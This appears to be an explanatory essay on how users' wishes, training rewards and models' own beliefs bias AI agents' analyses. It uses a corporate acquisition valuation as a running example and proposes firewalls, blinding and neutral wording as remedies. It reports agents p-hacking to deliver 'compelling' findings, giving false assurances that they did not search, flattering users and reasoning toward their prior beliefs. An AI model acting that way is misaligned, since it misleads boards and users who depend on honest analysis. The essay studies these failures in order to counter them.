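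Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and run their own analysis programs, could do this in minutes. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues tested them in 2026 on four published studies that had found no effect. In 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex, both agents refused an explicit request to produce significant results and called it misconduct.

Newer agents did much worse when the request sounded respectable. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero, and asked them for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time. An honest analysis chosen in advance would have produced one about 5% of the time.

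A rough calculation shows how much searching this implies. If an agent runs *n* independent analyses on data with no real effects, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which reaches 54% after about 15 analyses and 88% after about 41. Analyses of the same data overlap, so agents that reported any significant result they found would probably have needed even more analyses to reach these rates.

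The request asked for something compelling, so an agent that looked for the strongest pattern was arguably doing its job. But it then reported a p-value that would be valid only if it had not searched. Some agents tried to correct for the number of analyses, but Gunsilius and colleagues found that this didn't fix the problem, because the agents had also chosen which analyses to count after seeing the data.

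Some agents behaved similarly on real data. The researchers reset an agent, ran it again on different parts of the same data, and checked whether it chose its original analysis more often when that analysis looked significant. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to choose its original analysis when the result looked significant, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its searching, but still chose its original analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's assurance that it did not search for a particular result is therefore weak evidence that it didn't.

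A user can also bias the conclusion without changing the statistics. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) had Claude Code and Codex, using Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. According to *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a guide for Codex users, prompts that encouraged the agent to confirm the hypothesis raised the share of verdicts supporting it from 10% to 90%. The agent ran the same analysis but changed which results it reported. It apparently dropped its rule for deciding what counted as support, which would be harder to notice than if it had loosened the rule.

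The same guide describes a test in which Codex had to judge whether published findings could be reproduced. When a prompt encouraged it to confirm the findings, its accuracy rose from 62.1% to 74.1% on those that could be reproduced, but fell from 90% to 60% on those that could not. Codex had become more likely to agree in both cases, so someone who checked only the reproducible findings would have concluded that the prompt had improved its judgment.

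### Reporting lines compared with stated wishes

The evidence that a stated wish affects agents' conclusions is much stronger than the evidence that a reporting line does. Stated wishes affected results in several kinds of task and in models as recent as Opus 5.5, while the evidence for reporting lines comes from one invented company and a group of weaker models. The sizes of the two effects can't be compared directly, because the experiments used different tasks, models and measures. The reporting line shifted a budget by 3.8 points, and the stated wish raised false findings from 5% to 54%.

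The remedy that worked best in So and Imas's experiments was also a stated wish, an explicit instruction to ignore the bonus. In So's profit experiment, the models reported to both the board and the finance chief, but a sentence about profit still made them less likely to warn the board. A company that made its agent report to the board but let the finance chief write its instructions would probably fix the smaller source of bias, the reporting line, and leave the larger one, the instructions.

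Even a legitimate wish can tilt an agent's conclusions. The coding agents refused to manufacture significant results when asked outright, but they came close to doing so when asked for a compelling finding. Unlike the Merrill e-mails, an instruction to maximise growth would look innocent to anyone who later examined the agent's records.

An experiment could compare the two influences directly by varying both the supervisor and the stated goal on the same task with current models. It could be inexpensive, since repeating all 3,600 trials of So's main profit experiment would cost about $123 by his estimate.

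## Could a firewall keep the user's wishes out of the agent's work?

An agent can't favor a wish it doesn't know about. The company in the acquisition example could therefore put someone between the finance chief and the agent, as banks put lawyers and compliance officers between bankers and analysts. The company's top lawyer, who earns nothing extra if the deal closes, could build this barrier in five steps, each with a precedent in the bank rules.

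| Step in the acquisition | Bank rule it copies |
|---|---|
| The lawyer, not the finance chief, writes the agent's question | Bankers had no say in which individual companies analysts covered (settlement) |
| He removes the bonus and any sign of what she wants | Physical separation, meant to stop even unintentional flows of information (settlement) |
| The agent gathers its own documents | Analysts who vetted a company's offering documents did so without bankers present (settlement) |
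| Nobody with a stake comments on drafts | Bankers may not review research before publication (Rule 2241) |
| The company records all contact with the agent | Chaperones, and written logs of some conversations (settlement) |

The finance chief might have asked the agent to show that $400 million is a fair price. The lawyer would ask what the rival is worth and decide in advance which answers would justify buying it. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, Claude Code cited a decision rule it had set beforehand in 10 of 20 conclusions under a plain prompt, but in only 2 of 20 when the prompt also stated a belief. If the lawyer wrote the rule, he would notice when the agent dropped it.

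The second step has a small precedent in FINRA's rules. A brokerage must normally disclose that an affiliate has earned fees outside investment banking from a company the brokerage rates. It can skip this disclosure if it keeps its analysts from learning of the fees, presumably because a payment they don't know about can't sway them. The lawyer would treat the bonus the same way.

The ban on comments needs an exception for factual errors. FINRA lets a company check parts of an analyst's draft report about it, but only after the brokerage removes the summary, the rating and the price target. If the analyst then wants to change the rating, legal or compliance staff must approve the change in writing, and the firm keeps the drafts for three years. Bankers may not check even those parts. The finance chief has a banker's interest in the deal, but like the company under review, she knows things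 the report's author may not. Letting her correct the facts without seeing the valuation seems a reasonable compromise.

### What is easier with software

According to the SEC's list of undertakings, the settlement required written logs only for certain conversations, such as when an analyst spoke about a share offering to ten or more of the bank's salespeople. A bank could not record everything its bankers said to analysts in person. But an agent receives all its instructions and evidence as text or files, so the company can keep all of it, along with every calculation the agent ran.

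These records can expose a bias that is not visible in the finished report. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave each agent one short paragraph stating a belief, for instance for or against immigration, and told them all to analyse the same data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical analyses in ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents given opposite beliefs tended to report different findings, often opposite ones, on immigration and three other subjects. Yet when another AI model checked the 160 reports for serious errors, it passed 137. People with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field judged 40 of the reports, and a majority of reviewers passed 31.

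The logs showed how the agents' results diverged, which the reviewers couldn't see. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap grew as they decided what to try next, and again when they chose which analysis to report. After getting much the same negative result, an agent with anti-immigration views treated it as evidence, while one with pro-immigration views blamed differences between countries and looked for a better method. A board member who read either report would probably have found nothing wrong with it.

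Another advantage of an agent over a human analyst is that the lawyer can start a new session in which the agent hasn't been told that the chief executive loves the deal. An analyst who has heard this can't forget it. The lawyer can also run the agent with and without each of the finance chief's corrections to see how much each one changes the valuation, and should recheck a supposedly factual correction that adds $50 million.

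### What is harder with software

A bank analyst who felt pressure could report it, and the settlement required staff to do so. An agent may not recognise a loaded instruction as pressure, and it has nobody to tell unless the company sets up a channel for reporting it. The finance chief can also start a second agent outside the barrier. Miao and colleagues' agents took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68 per analysis, so she could get her own valuation quickly and cheaply. Picking among finished runs is a separate problem that a barrier doesn't solve.

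The agent's logs also don't record conversations between people. If the finance chief tells the lawyer that the board is keen, and the lawyer then words his question slightly more favorably, the log will contain only the question. In that case, the barrier has moved the pressure from the agent to the lawyer.

Strict barriers also block useful contact. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025) includes the complaint that bankers could not even alert an analyst to a client's request for an introduction. The finance chief may likewise know that the rival has just lost its largest customer, and she needs a way to pass this on. The cheapest is probably a written message that the lawyer reads first, which should cost less than a chaperone on every call.

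### Blinding the agent

Removing a fact seems to work better than asking a model to ignore it. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, using 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between flatmates about washing up. Every prompt contained both sides' accounts in full. They changed only which account the user called "my side" and which came first, so a fair judge would favour the same party in every version of a dispute.

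The two models, GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model, usually favoured whichever side was the user's. Christian and Mazor measured the shift in log-odds, where zero means that the label made no difference. GPT-4.1 shifted by 9.3 towards the user. Telling it not to be sycophantic overcorrected, producing a shift of 5.9 against the user. Other instructions, such as to imagine that it didn't know which side was the user's, left shifts of 2.5 to 6.6 towards the user.

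The researchers then replaced "my side" and "their side" with random letters and gave the dispute to a fresh copy of the model. The copy couldn't favour the user because it didn't know which side was the user's. The original model usually adopted the copy's answer, but GPT-4.1 did so more often when the answer suited the user (83% of the time) than when it didn't (76%). Some of the bias may come back if an agent that knows about the bonus writes the final version, so the lawyer should send the blinded agent's report straight to the board.

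The blinding also has to happen outside the original conversation. In a related test on decisions about people, such as loan applications, Christian and Mazor gave the model a version without race and gender and told it to forget the original, which was still in the conversation. GPT-4.1's answers were further from those of a truly blinded copy than when it had no instruction. Models were also unreliable at removing the information themselves. GPT-4.1 left "he" or "she" in 18% to 33% of the prompts it redacted, depending on the instruction, and Qwen did so in well over half.

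These results are hard to reconcile with the bonus experiments, where So and Imas removed about 80% of the effect by naming the bonus as a conflict and telling models to disregard it. The models and tasks were different, and a precise warning about one payment may be easier to follow than a general request to be fair. Taking the bonus out of the file still looks safer than a warning, where the company can do it. Changing only the supervisor isn't enough, since models that could still see the pay document made somewhat larger cuts when the bonus was at risk, even for the auditor.

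Both of Christian and Mazor's models are now old, and a one-word verdict on a domestic quarrel is very different from a valuation. But the basic advantage of blinding doesn't depend on the model, because no model can respond to information it doesn't have and can't infer.

### Neutral wording

If the lawyer can't remove a wish entirely, he can reword the request. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a chatbot user who recommends asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas, so that the model "can't predict what you want to hear". Controlled tests partly support this advice.

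In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) wrote 40 debatable questions and turned each into matching statements with varying degrees of confidence. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave almost no sycophantic answers to the questions, according to two AI graders. The models were more sycophantic towards the statements, especially when the user sounded certain.

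The researchers then tested ways to reduce sycophancy in answers to the statements. On their statistical scale, where lower means less sycophantic, answers scored 1.13 with no remedy, 0.51 when the prompt told the model not to be sycophantic, and 0.16 when the model turned the statement into a question before answering. The score was lowest, at −0.55, when a separate model rewrote the statement and passed on only the question. As with blinding, it helped to keep the original wording from the model that answered.

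But a request phrased as a question can still reveal what the user wants. In Parikh's *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), 106 models answered yes or no about 20 personal decisions, such as what to call a cat. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", models agreed 24 percentage points more often than when the user asked only the question. Agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models. So whoever rewrites the finance chief's request has to delete her preference as well as change the grammar.

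Parikh's results also suggest that some models have learnt to resist a particular phrase. Many newer models agreed *less* when the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when the user asked neutrally. GPT-5.6 Luna's agreement fell by 28 points after "right?" but rose by 48 when the user claimed to have settled on the name. A company that tested such an agent only with questions ending in "right?" would wrongly conclude that users' preferences don't sway it.

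Models' answers varied widely with the wording of the prompt, even when it stated no preference. On average, they said yes 71% of the time to "Should I go with Luna?", 48% to "Is Luna the better choice?", and 31% to the second question when the prompt also named the other option. The lawyer's choice between "Should we buy the rival?" and "Is buying the rival better than the alternatives?" may matter, even though he has no preference. He could at least avoid a yes-or-no question by asking for a range of values and the assumptions behind it.

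### Clues, missing documents and missing facts

Even if the lawyer does all this well, the agent can probably still guess that somebody wants the deal, because companies seldom pay for a valuation of a business they have no interest in. A folder called "Post-merger plan" or a forecast with suspiciously smooth growth would also reveal this. A filter can catch an explicit preference but is worse at catching one expressed in technical language, as Zhao and colleagues found with financial questions.

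The lawyer could go further and hide which side the company is on, like Christian and Mazor's random letters. The agent would value the rival without knowing whether its client was a buyer or a seller, and without seeing the $400 million price, which might pull its estimate towards it. But a buyer pays partly for the savings from combining the two businesses, and the agent can't estimate those without knowing who the buyer is. The lawyer could first have the agent value the rival as a standalone business and record the result. The lawyer could then reveal the buyer and ask for a separate estimate of the savings, so that the directors can see how much of the price depends on those savings.

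The choice of evidence is a harder problem. The agent can search public records, but the rival's private accounts come through the finance chief's team, which also wrote the forecasts. An agent that doesn't know her wishes will still produce a high valuation if it has only her optimistic numbers. The lawyer could have the rival send its documents directly to him, and give the board a list of everything the agent requested and didn't get. He can't do much about what the finance chief's staff know but haven't written down.

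Removing any mention of her bonus from the file also removes a good reason to distrust those forecasts. The lawyer could label them "unverified", so that the agent is careful with them but doesn't learn whether they might be too high or too low. Or he could have a second agent that knows about the bonus check the forecasts before the first one uses them. That agent could be biased too, but its mistakes should be easier to spot because it would be checking growth rates and margins rather than recommending a price. Christian and Mazor note that knowing a fact sometimes makes a decision fairer.

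### The agent's own leanings

Even a perfect firewall between the agent and the finance chief would not remove the beliefs the agent held before it opened the file. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, tested how much such beliefs matter by giving agents identical numbers under different labels, without telling them which answer to prefer.

Yang first measured the agents' beliefs by asking each one, in 162 comparisons per subject, which of two claims was more likely. All four agents rated alcohol a more likely cause of throat cancer than COVID-19 vaccination. They also rated fraud more likely in Venezuela's 2024 election than in the American one, and a Turkish victory over Cyprus more likely than a Chinese victory over Taiwan.

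The agents then analysed invented data on each subject. One set contained 20,000 medical records, and the agent had to decide whether an exposure caused cancer. The exposure's label was alcohol, vaccination or just "exposure X", but the numbers were the same. There were three subjects, ten versions of each dataset and three labels, and each of the four agents analysed every combination five times, for a total of 1,800 runs.

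In the medical data, the exposure nearly doubled the odds of cancer. An agent could find this by adjusting for patients' characteristics from before the exposure. The trap was to also adjust for doctor visits and medicines recorded afterwards, which made the harm look smaller or disappear. Yang built a second medical dataset, used in another 600 runs, in which the exposure was harmless and the same mistake made it look harmful.

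| Agent | Extra "yes" answers for alcohol over vaccination, exposure harmful | The same, exposure harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 points | 24 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70 points | 44 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 88 points | 56 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No effect | 6 points |

The other two topics gave similar results. Agents estimated more manipulation when the election was labeled Venezuelan, and a higher chance of victory when the attacker was labeled Turkey. GPT-5.6 Sol was again the exception on the military question, where its yes-or-no answers hardly changed with the label. However, its conclusions about the election changed with its beliefs.

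It could sometimes be sensible for an agent's prior opinion to affect its conclusions. Suppose the data would be four times as likely if the exposure were harmful as if it were harmless. An agent should then multiply its odds of harm by four, so one that starts with a 10% belief in harm should end at about 31%, and one that starts at 60% should end at about 86%. They would give opposite verdicts on the same evidence, though neither had misread it. Prior knowledge can also make a valuer more useful, for example if the valuer knows that most forecasts of the kind being assessed turn out too high. But a board that asks what the documents show may not realise that the answer also reflects the agent's prior opinion of the industry.

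Judging by the logs, Claude Opus 4.8 seems to have gone beyond sensible updating and kept looking after an unwelcome result. Once it had run the correct analysis on the harmful exposure, it ran about one more command on average if the exposure was labelled alcohol, and between four and five if it was labelled vaccination. It based its final answer on the flawed adjustment in 6% of alcohol runs and 66% of vaccination runs.

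When the exposure was harmless, Gemini and GLM chose the flawed adjustment for later doctor's visits only in the alcohol study, where it produced the harm they expected. An honest belief that these visits matter more in vaccine studies wouldn't explain this, because an agent with that belief should have favoured the adjustment for vaccines in both datasets. Yang calls the result suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, a search that favours the conclusion the agent already held. "Suggestive" seems about right, since the pattern was clearest in the medical task and didn't appear in every measure or agent.

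GPT-5.6 Sol's consistency is encouraging, and Yang's reading of its reasoning suggests that it often applied a fixed rule regardless of the result. But a consistent agent can still be inaccurate, and when the exposure was harmless, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly answered yes in 26% of vaccination runs, 32% of alcohol runs and 40% of runs with "exposure X". A company could use Yang's method to choose an agent by giving candidates the same accounts under different company names. It should also include some cases where it knows the right answer.

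### Narrowing the agent's choices

Yang reports that more precise instructions reduced the effect of GLM-5.2's beliefs on its answers about the harmful exposure. With the original task, it answered yes in 100% of alcohol runs and 12% of vaccination runs, a gap of 88 points. Adding a sentence stating that the aim was to measure the exposure's total effect reduced the gap to 72 points. When Yang also made clear that the visits and medicines came after the exposure, the gap fell to 54 points. Even then, GLM-5.2 was wrong about the vaccine more than half the time.

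Miao and colleagues saw something similar when they specified in advance the exact quantity their agents had to estimate. Agents with opposite beliefs still reported different results, because they could choose the data, the adjustments and the statistical model.

Letting the agent gather its own documents frees it from the finance chief's selection but gives it more choices, and so more room for its own leanings. The lawyer can take some of those choices away by specifying the valuation method, the comparable companies and the years of accounts to use. Each of these decisions can move the price by millions, so whoever makes them has much of the power that the barrier was supposed to take from the finance chief. Unlike a bank's research managers, the lawyer probably doesn't know how to value a company, and the people in the company who do mostly work for the finance chief.

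## What takes the place of pay for an AI agent?

A barrier can keep the finance chief's wishes out of one assignment, but it can't remove a model's general habit of agreeing with people. Analysts developed such a habit partly because bankers influenced their bonuses. An AI agent isn't paid, but three other things might encourage the same habit: training that rewards users' approval, customers' choice of which model to keep using, and the developer's revenue.

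All three work more slowly than a bonus. An analyst could flatter a client this month and earn more in December. The finance chief's approval of today's report can at most affect a later version of the model, as one opinion among many. So the tastes that users share matter more here than her own.

### How training can reward agreement

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which doesn't make it a useful assistant. Many then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works roughly like this:

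1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. The developer uses many such choices to build a reward model, a second program that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them.
4. The developer adjusts the language model so that it gives high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

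A liking for agreement can enter at the second step. A simple version of the resulting reward is

R = Q + w × A

where Q is the answer's quality, A is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the weight that raters give to agreement. Suppose a user writes that $400 million seems a fair price for the rival, and the model can give one of two answers. With invented scores and a weight of 3, the rewards are:

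| Answer | Quality | Agreement | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is worth about $340 million" (more accurate) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| "$400 million is fair" (less accurate) | 6 | 1 | 9 |

The agreeable answer wins by one point although its quality is two points lower, and it would win at any weight above 2. The weight comes from the raters' choices, so nobody at the developer has to choose it or even know about it. Under the formula developers commonly use to turn choices into scores, a one-point lead means about 73% of raters would pick the agreeable answer. If they had judged only quality, about 88% would have picked the accurate one.

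The fourth step can then turn a moderate preference into a strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how far training moves a model for a given reward. When only two answers are possible, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(β × lead), where β measures how hard the developer pushes towards high rewards. If the model originally gave the agreeable answer 20% of the time, a β of 1 raises this to 40% and a β of 3 to 83%.

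This training changes a model's answer little if the model already gave the same one nearly every time, as it might for simple arithmetic. It can change a valuation far more, because many different figures are defensible. In experiments with several models, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement with a user's false belief, and that this predicted which way the models' behaviour changed.

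This mechanism would explain why stated wishes affect agents much more reliably than reporting lines do. Raters can see what a user says and reward an answer for going along with it. They probably see few examples in which the only clue to what someone wants is a bonus mentioned in a separate file.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly attributes the behaviour to a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together with other changes, the new reward seems to have weakened the main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", so OpenAI had accidentally raised w in the formula.

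The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no pre-release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. User approval had therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release.

OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help users who come to regret being flattered, but it would do less for a board when the user is a finance chief, who may never become dissatisfied once she has collected her bonus.

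*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of building a chat model for public use, describes the same problem with the thumbs-up button. Users tended to press it at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common, so a reward based on it favoured flattery. The builders decided not to train directly on such signals and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

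### How much raters like agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) has since measured how much the people who compare answers favour agreement. It used an AI model to grade how far each answer in three public collections of human choices agreed with the user. The grader matched the majority of human judges about 92% of the time. The table shows how often raters chose the more agreeable answer minus how often they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

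| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers imagining that they had written the request | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public comparing chatbots | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Raters from five countries, in a project on diverse values | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement was weak overall, and in all three collections the two answers were usually equally agreeable. Much of the preference was also reasonable, because it appeared where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human ratings don't simply teach models to flatter. But Chatbot Arena users clearly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims and the Community Alignment raters didn't, so w seems to depend heavily on who does the rating and what they think their job is.

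Even a weak preference can matter if training optimizes for it strongly enough. If only 52% of raters in the example above chose the agreeable answer, its lead would shrink from 1 point to 0.08, but a β of 20 would still raise the share of agreeable answers from 20% to 55%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a model rewarded for agreeing with users who are right may learn to agree with users in general.

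Developers can replace human raters with an AI judge that scores answers against written criteria, but the criteria can also favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with criteria that emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the criteria played those values down. The researchers deliberately chose values likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Still, a developer could write "be supportive" into its criteria without meaning to encourage flattery.

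### Which model customers keep using

Even if developers never trained on ratings, customers could reward agreement by staying with the models that agree with them. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The 11 models in the study endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people giving advice did. Three experiments with 2,405 participants then examined how people respond to such endorsement.

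In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged their side to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot were 25% more convinced afterwards that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or try to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the live chat, those who got the sycophantic chatbot also said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions.

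According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the other chatbot in the live experiment had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would presumably prefer a less critical chatbot. The experiments had no neutral adviser, so they don't show that people prefer flattery to a balanced answer. They also measured what participants said they would do, not whether they came back.

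Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked whether people want more agreement than they already get. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that included investing money and forecasting a company's earnings. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. Arguments supporting the participant's leaning made up 62% of those the ordinary chatbot raised and 77% of those the more sycophantic one raised.

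Participants liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less than the ordinary one. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this last difference was only marginally significant. It also helped them less. The ordinary chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, while the more sycophantic one did not detectably bring them closer. The ordinary chatbot also made answers more accurate where a correct answer existed.

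Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the participants' standard opening messages to 102 other models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Astra. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average, but there was no significant trend after 2024.

The two studies are compatible if people like agreement only up to a point. Customers' choices would then keep models about as agreeable as they are now. The problem wouldn't steadily worsen, but developers would have little commercial reason to reduce it.

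Neither study covers a user like the finance chief, though. Participants were deciding for themselves, and in most of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks their payment depended on the decision. If the finance chief picks the model, she may well want more sycophancy than people who bear the consequences of the advice.

### The developer's revenue

A developer's revenue influences its model only through the people who decide what to train the model on and which version to release. Unlike banking fees, this revenue doesn't depend on a particular deal. The developer of the finance chief's agent presumably earns the same whether or not the acquisition goes ahead, so it has a general interest in customers who return but no reason to favour this deal.

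Trading commissions are the closer comparison, since they rewarded accuracy as well as optimism. A developer that sells to businesses could lose customers if its model's valuations turned out to be poor. But the customers would have to notice and blame the model rather than the forecasts or the economy. Users approve of an answer within seconds, while it may take years to become clear that an acquisition was bad.

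Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces will reduce sycophancy and suggest that regulators could require developers to test for it before release. Conlon and Schwardmann's results weaken the argument that sycophancy will grow, but not the case for testing.

### Keeping interested parties out of the reward

Compensation separation took decisions about analysts' pay away from bankers. The equivalent for AI would take decisions about an agent's reward away from people who gain from a particular answer. The Global Settlement let customers' evaluations count towards analysts' pay, but those customers relied on the research. The person who gives an agent's report a thumbs-up may be the finance chief, whose position is closer to the banker's than to the customers'.

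The easiest change is to use ratings from people with no stake in any particular deal, because developers already pay such raters. These raters can still be biased. The paid workers behind HH-RLHF gained nothing from agreement but still leaned towards it, perhaps because they had to imagine being the user. A developer could instead ask raters to imagine being a director who will vote on the report. The raters would also need to know something about valuation, or they might reward whichever report sounded more confident, and qualified raters cost more. Hiring more raters may not cancel out their biases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions can share a bias, and that checking whether they agree with each other won't reveal it.

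*Scoring against later outcomes.* When setting analysts' pay, banks had to consider how well their recommendations had matched share prices. If a developer rewarded an agent's valuation only for being close to what the business proved to be worth, the agent would get no reward for agreeing with anyone. Shapira and colleagues similarly distinguish learned preferences from rewards that a computer can verify, such as whether a program passes its tests.

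This works well for a forecast of next quarter's sales but badly for an acquisition. An acquisition's outcome takes years to become clear, and by then the developer will have retired the model. If the board follows the agent's advice and rejects the deal, nobody learns what the purchase would have been worth. Luck also affects each result, so the developer would need many deals, and customers would have to share confidential figures about them. Training on old deals avoids the wait, but the model may already have read how they turned out. Analysts' short-term forecasts showed less bias than their long-term projections, and a developer that scored only what it could check quickly might likewise end up with agents whose long-term projections are more biased.

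*Keeping the commissioning user's approval out of training.* A developer could stop using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as a reward. It would lose some useful information, since OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A sensible compromise would be to have someone without a stake in the answer review it when a user complains, and to train on the reviewer's verdict.

The ban would also have to cover less obvious routes. OpenAI's decision to release the GPT-4o update depended on users' approval, so excluding button feedback from training would not have stopped that approval from influencing the model users received. A developer would need something like the settlement's general clause against indirect breaches. An agent's memory is another route, because it can store the finance chief's corrections and preferences without any training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues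 put a matching user profile directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

A developer could also keep the same raters and correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making sycophancy worse. In the example above, it would be one point, which makes the two rewards equal and leaves the agreeable answer at its original 20%. The penalty doesn't remove the sycophancy the model started with. The developer also has to recognise when the user is wrong, or it will penalise agreement even when the user is right.

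### Engagement as a breach of loyalty

These changes would cost developers money and might lose them customers, so developers may not make them voluntarily. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers already owe users a stronger duty than ordinary customer care. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who must put another person's interests first because that person depends on their judgement. Lange thinks a developer becomes a fiduciary when it designs an assistant that appears to act for the user and invites long-term reliance.

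He distinguishes three kinds of measurement a developer might train on. Training on signals that track real benefit to the user creates no conflict of interest. Satisfaction scores are an imperfect substitute, and relying on them is at first a failure of competence. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows the scores are misleading but doesn't fix them because that would reduce engagement. Training on engagement measures tied to retention or revenue is a conflict of interest from the start. By this test, the GPT-4o update looks more like incompetence than disloyalty, since OpenAI withdrew it within days.

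On Lange's account, the developer is in breach even if no user is harmed. He compares the developer to a trustee who puts the trust's money into a business she profits from. She has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because nobody can rely on a judgement made under that conflict. Users would then not need to prove that a particular answer had misled them, which is nearly impossible when each answer looks reasonable by itself.

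A fiduciary must eliminate such a conflict if possible, neutralise it if not, and stop the activity if neither is possible. To neutralise it, Lange would separate the teams responsible for engagement from those that design training, and add independent reviews and records of why the developer made each decision. This is close to what the settlement did with bankers and analysts. Lange admits that neutralising the conflict may be harder for AI, because engagement can be part of the training target. In that case, separating the teams doesn't help unless someone also changes the target.

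*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) similarly proposes that developers could still pursue engagement but would have to put users' interests first. Erickson answers the objection that a tool can't owe anyone loyalty by placing the duty on the companies that design and deploy it. He answers the objection that the duty is unworkable by arguing that doctors and lawyers manage to follow one. The comparison is imperfect, since a lawyer can consider one client's interests at a time, while a developer trains one model for customers who want different things. Erickson also concedes that an agent might override users for their own good, and says it should act as an adviser, not a moral authority.

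In 2019, Khan and Pozen raised a more basic objection to treating digital platforms in general as fiduciaries. They doubted that a company could be loyal to users when its business depends on exploiting their attention, or that anyone could enforce the duty across so many users. They also feared that the label would replace stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting his proposal to long-term assistants and presenting it as an addition to regulation. The narrower scope makes the duty easier to enforce, but the conflict in the business model remains. Lange addresses that conflict with the duty to stop, which a court or regulator would have to be bold to impose on a large developer.

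This duty, like the duty of loyalty that Genasci Smith and colleagues propose, is owed to the user, so the board could not invoke it. Lange also leaves open how it would apply in workplaces. The directors might still benefit, because a developer that made its model less sycophantic would do so for everyone who reads the model's reports. But they would benefit only in part because, as Lange notes, sycophancy can arise wherever developers use RLHF, however they make their money.

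## What if the user can rerun the agent and keep the answer they like?

The lawyer's barrier doesn't stop the finance chief from running the agent several times and sending the board only the report she prefers. A language model's output is partly random, so two runs with the same files and instructions can produce different recommendations.

### How picking changes the odds

Let p be the chance that a single run recommends buying when the deal is bad. The chance that n independent runs all advise against it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one recommends it is

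1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.2, this comes to 67% for five runs and 89% for ten. She would need five runs on average to get her first favourable report on a bad deal. Miao and colleagues paid $1.68 per analysis, so five runs would cost about $8.

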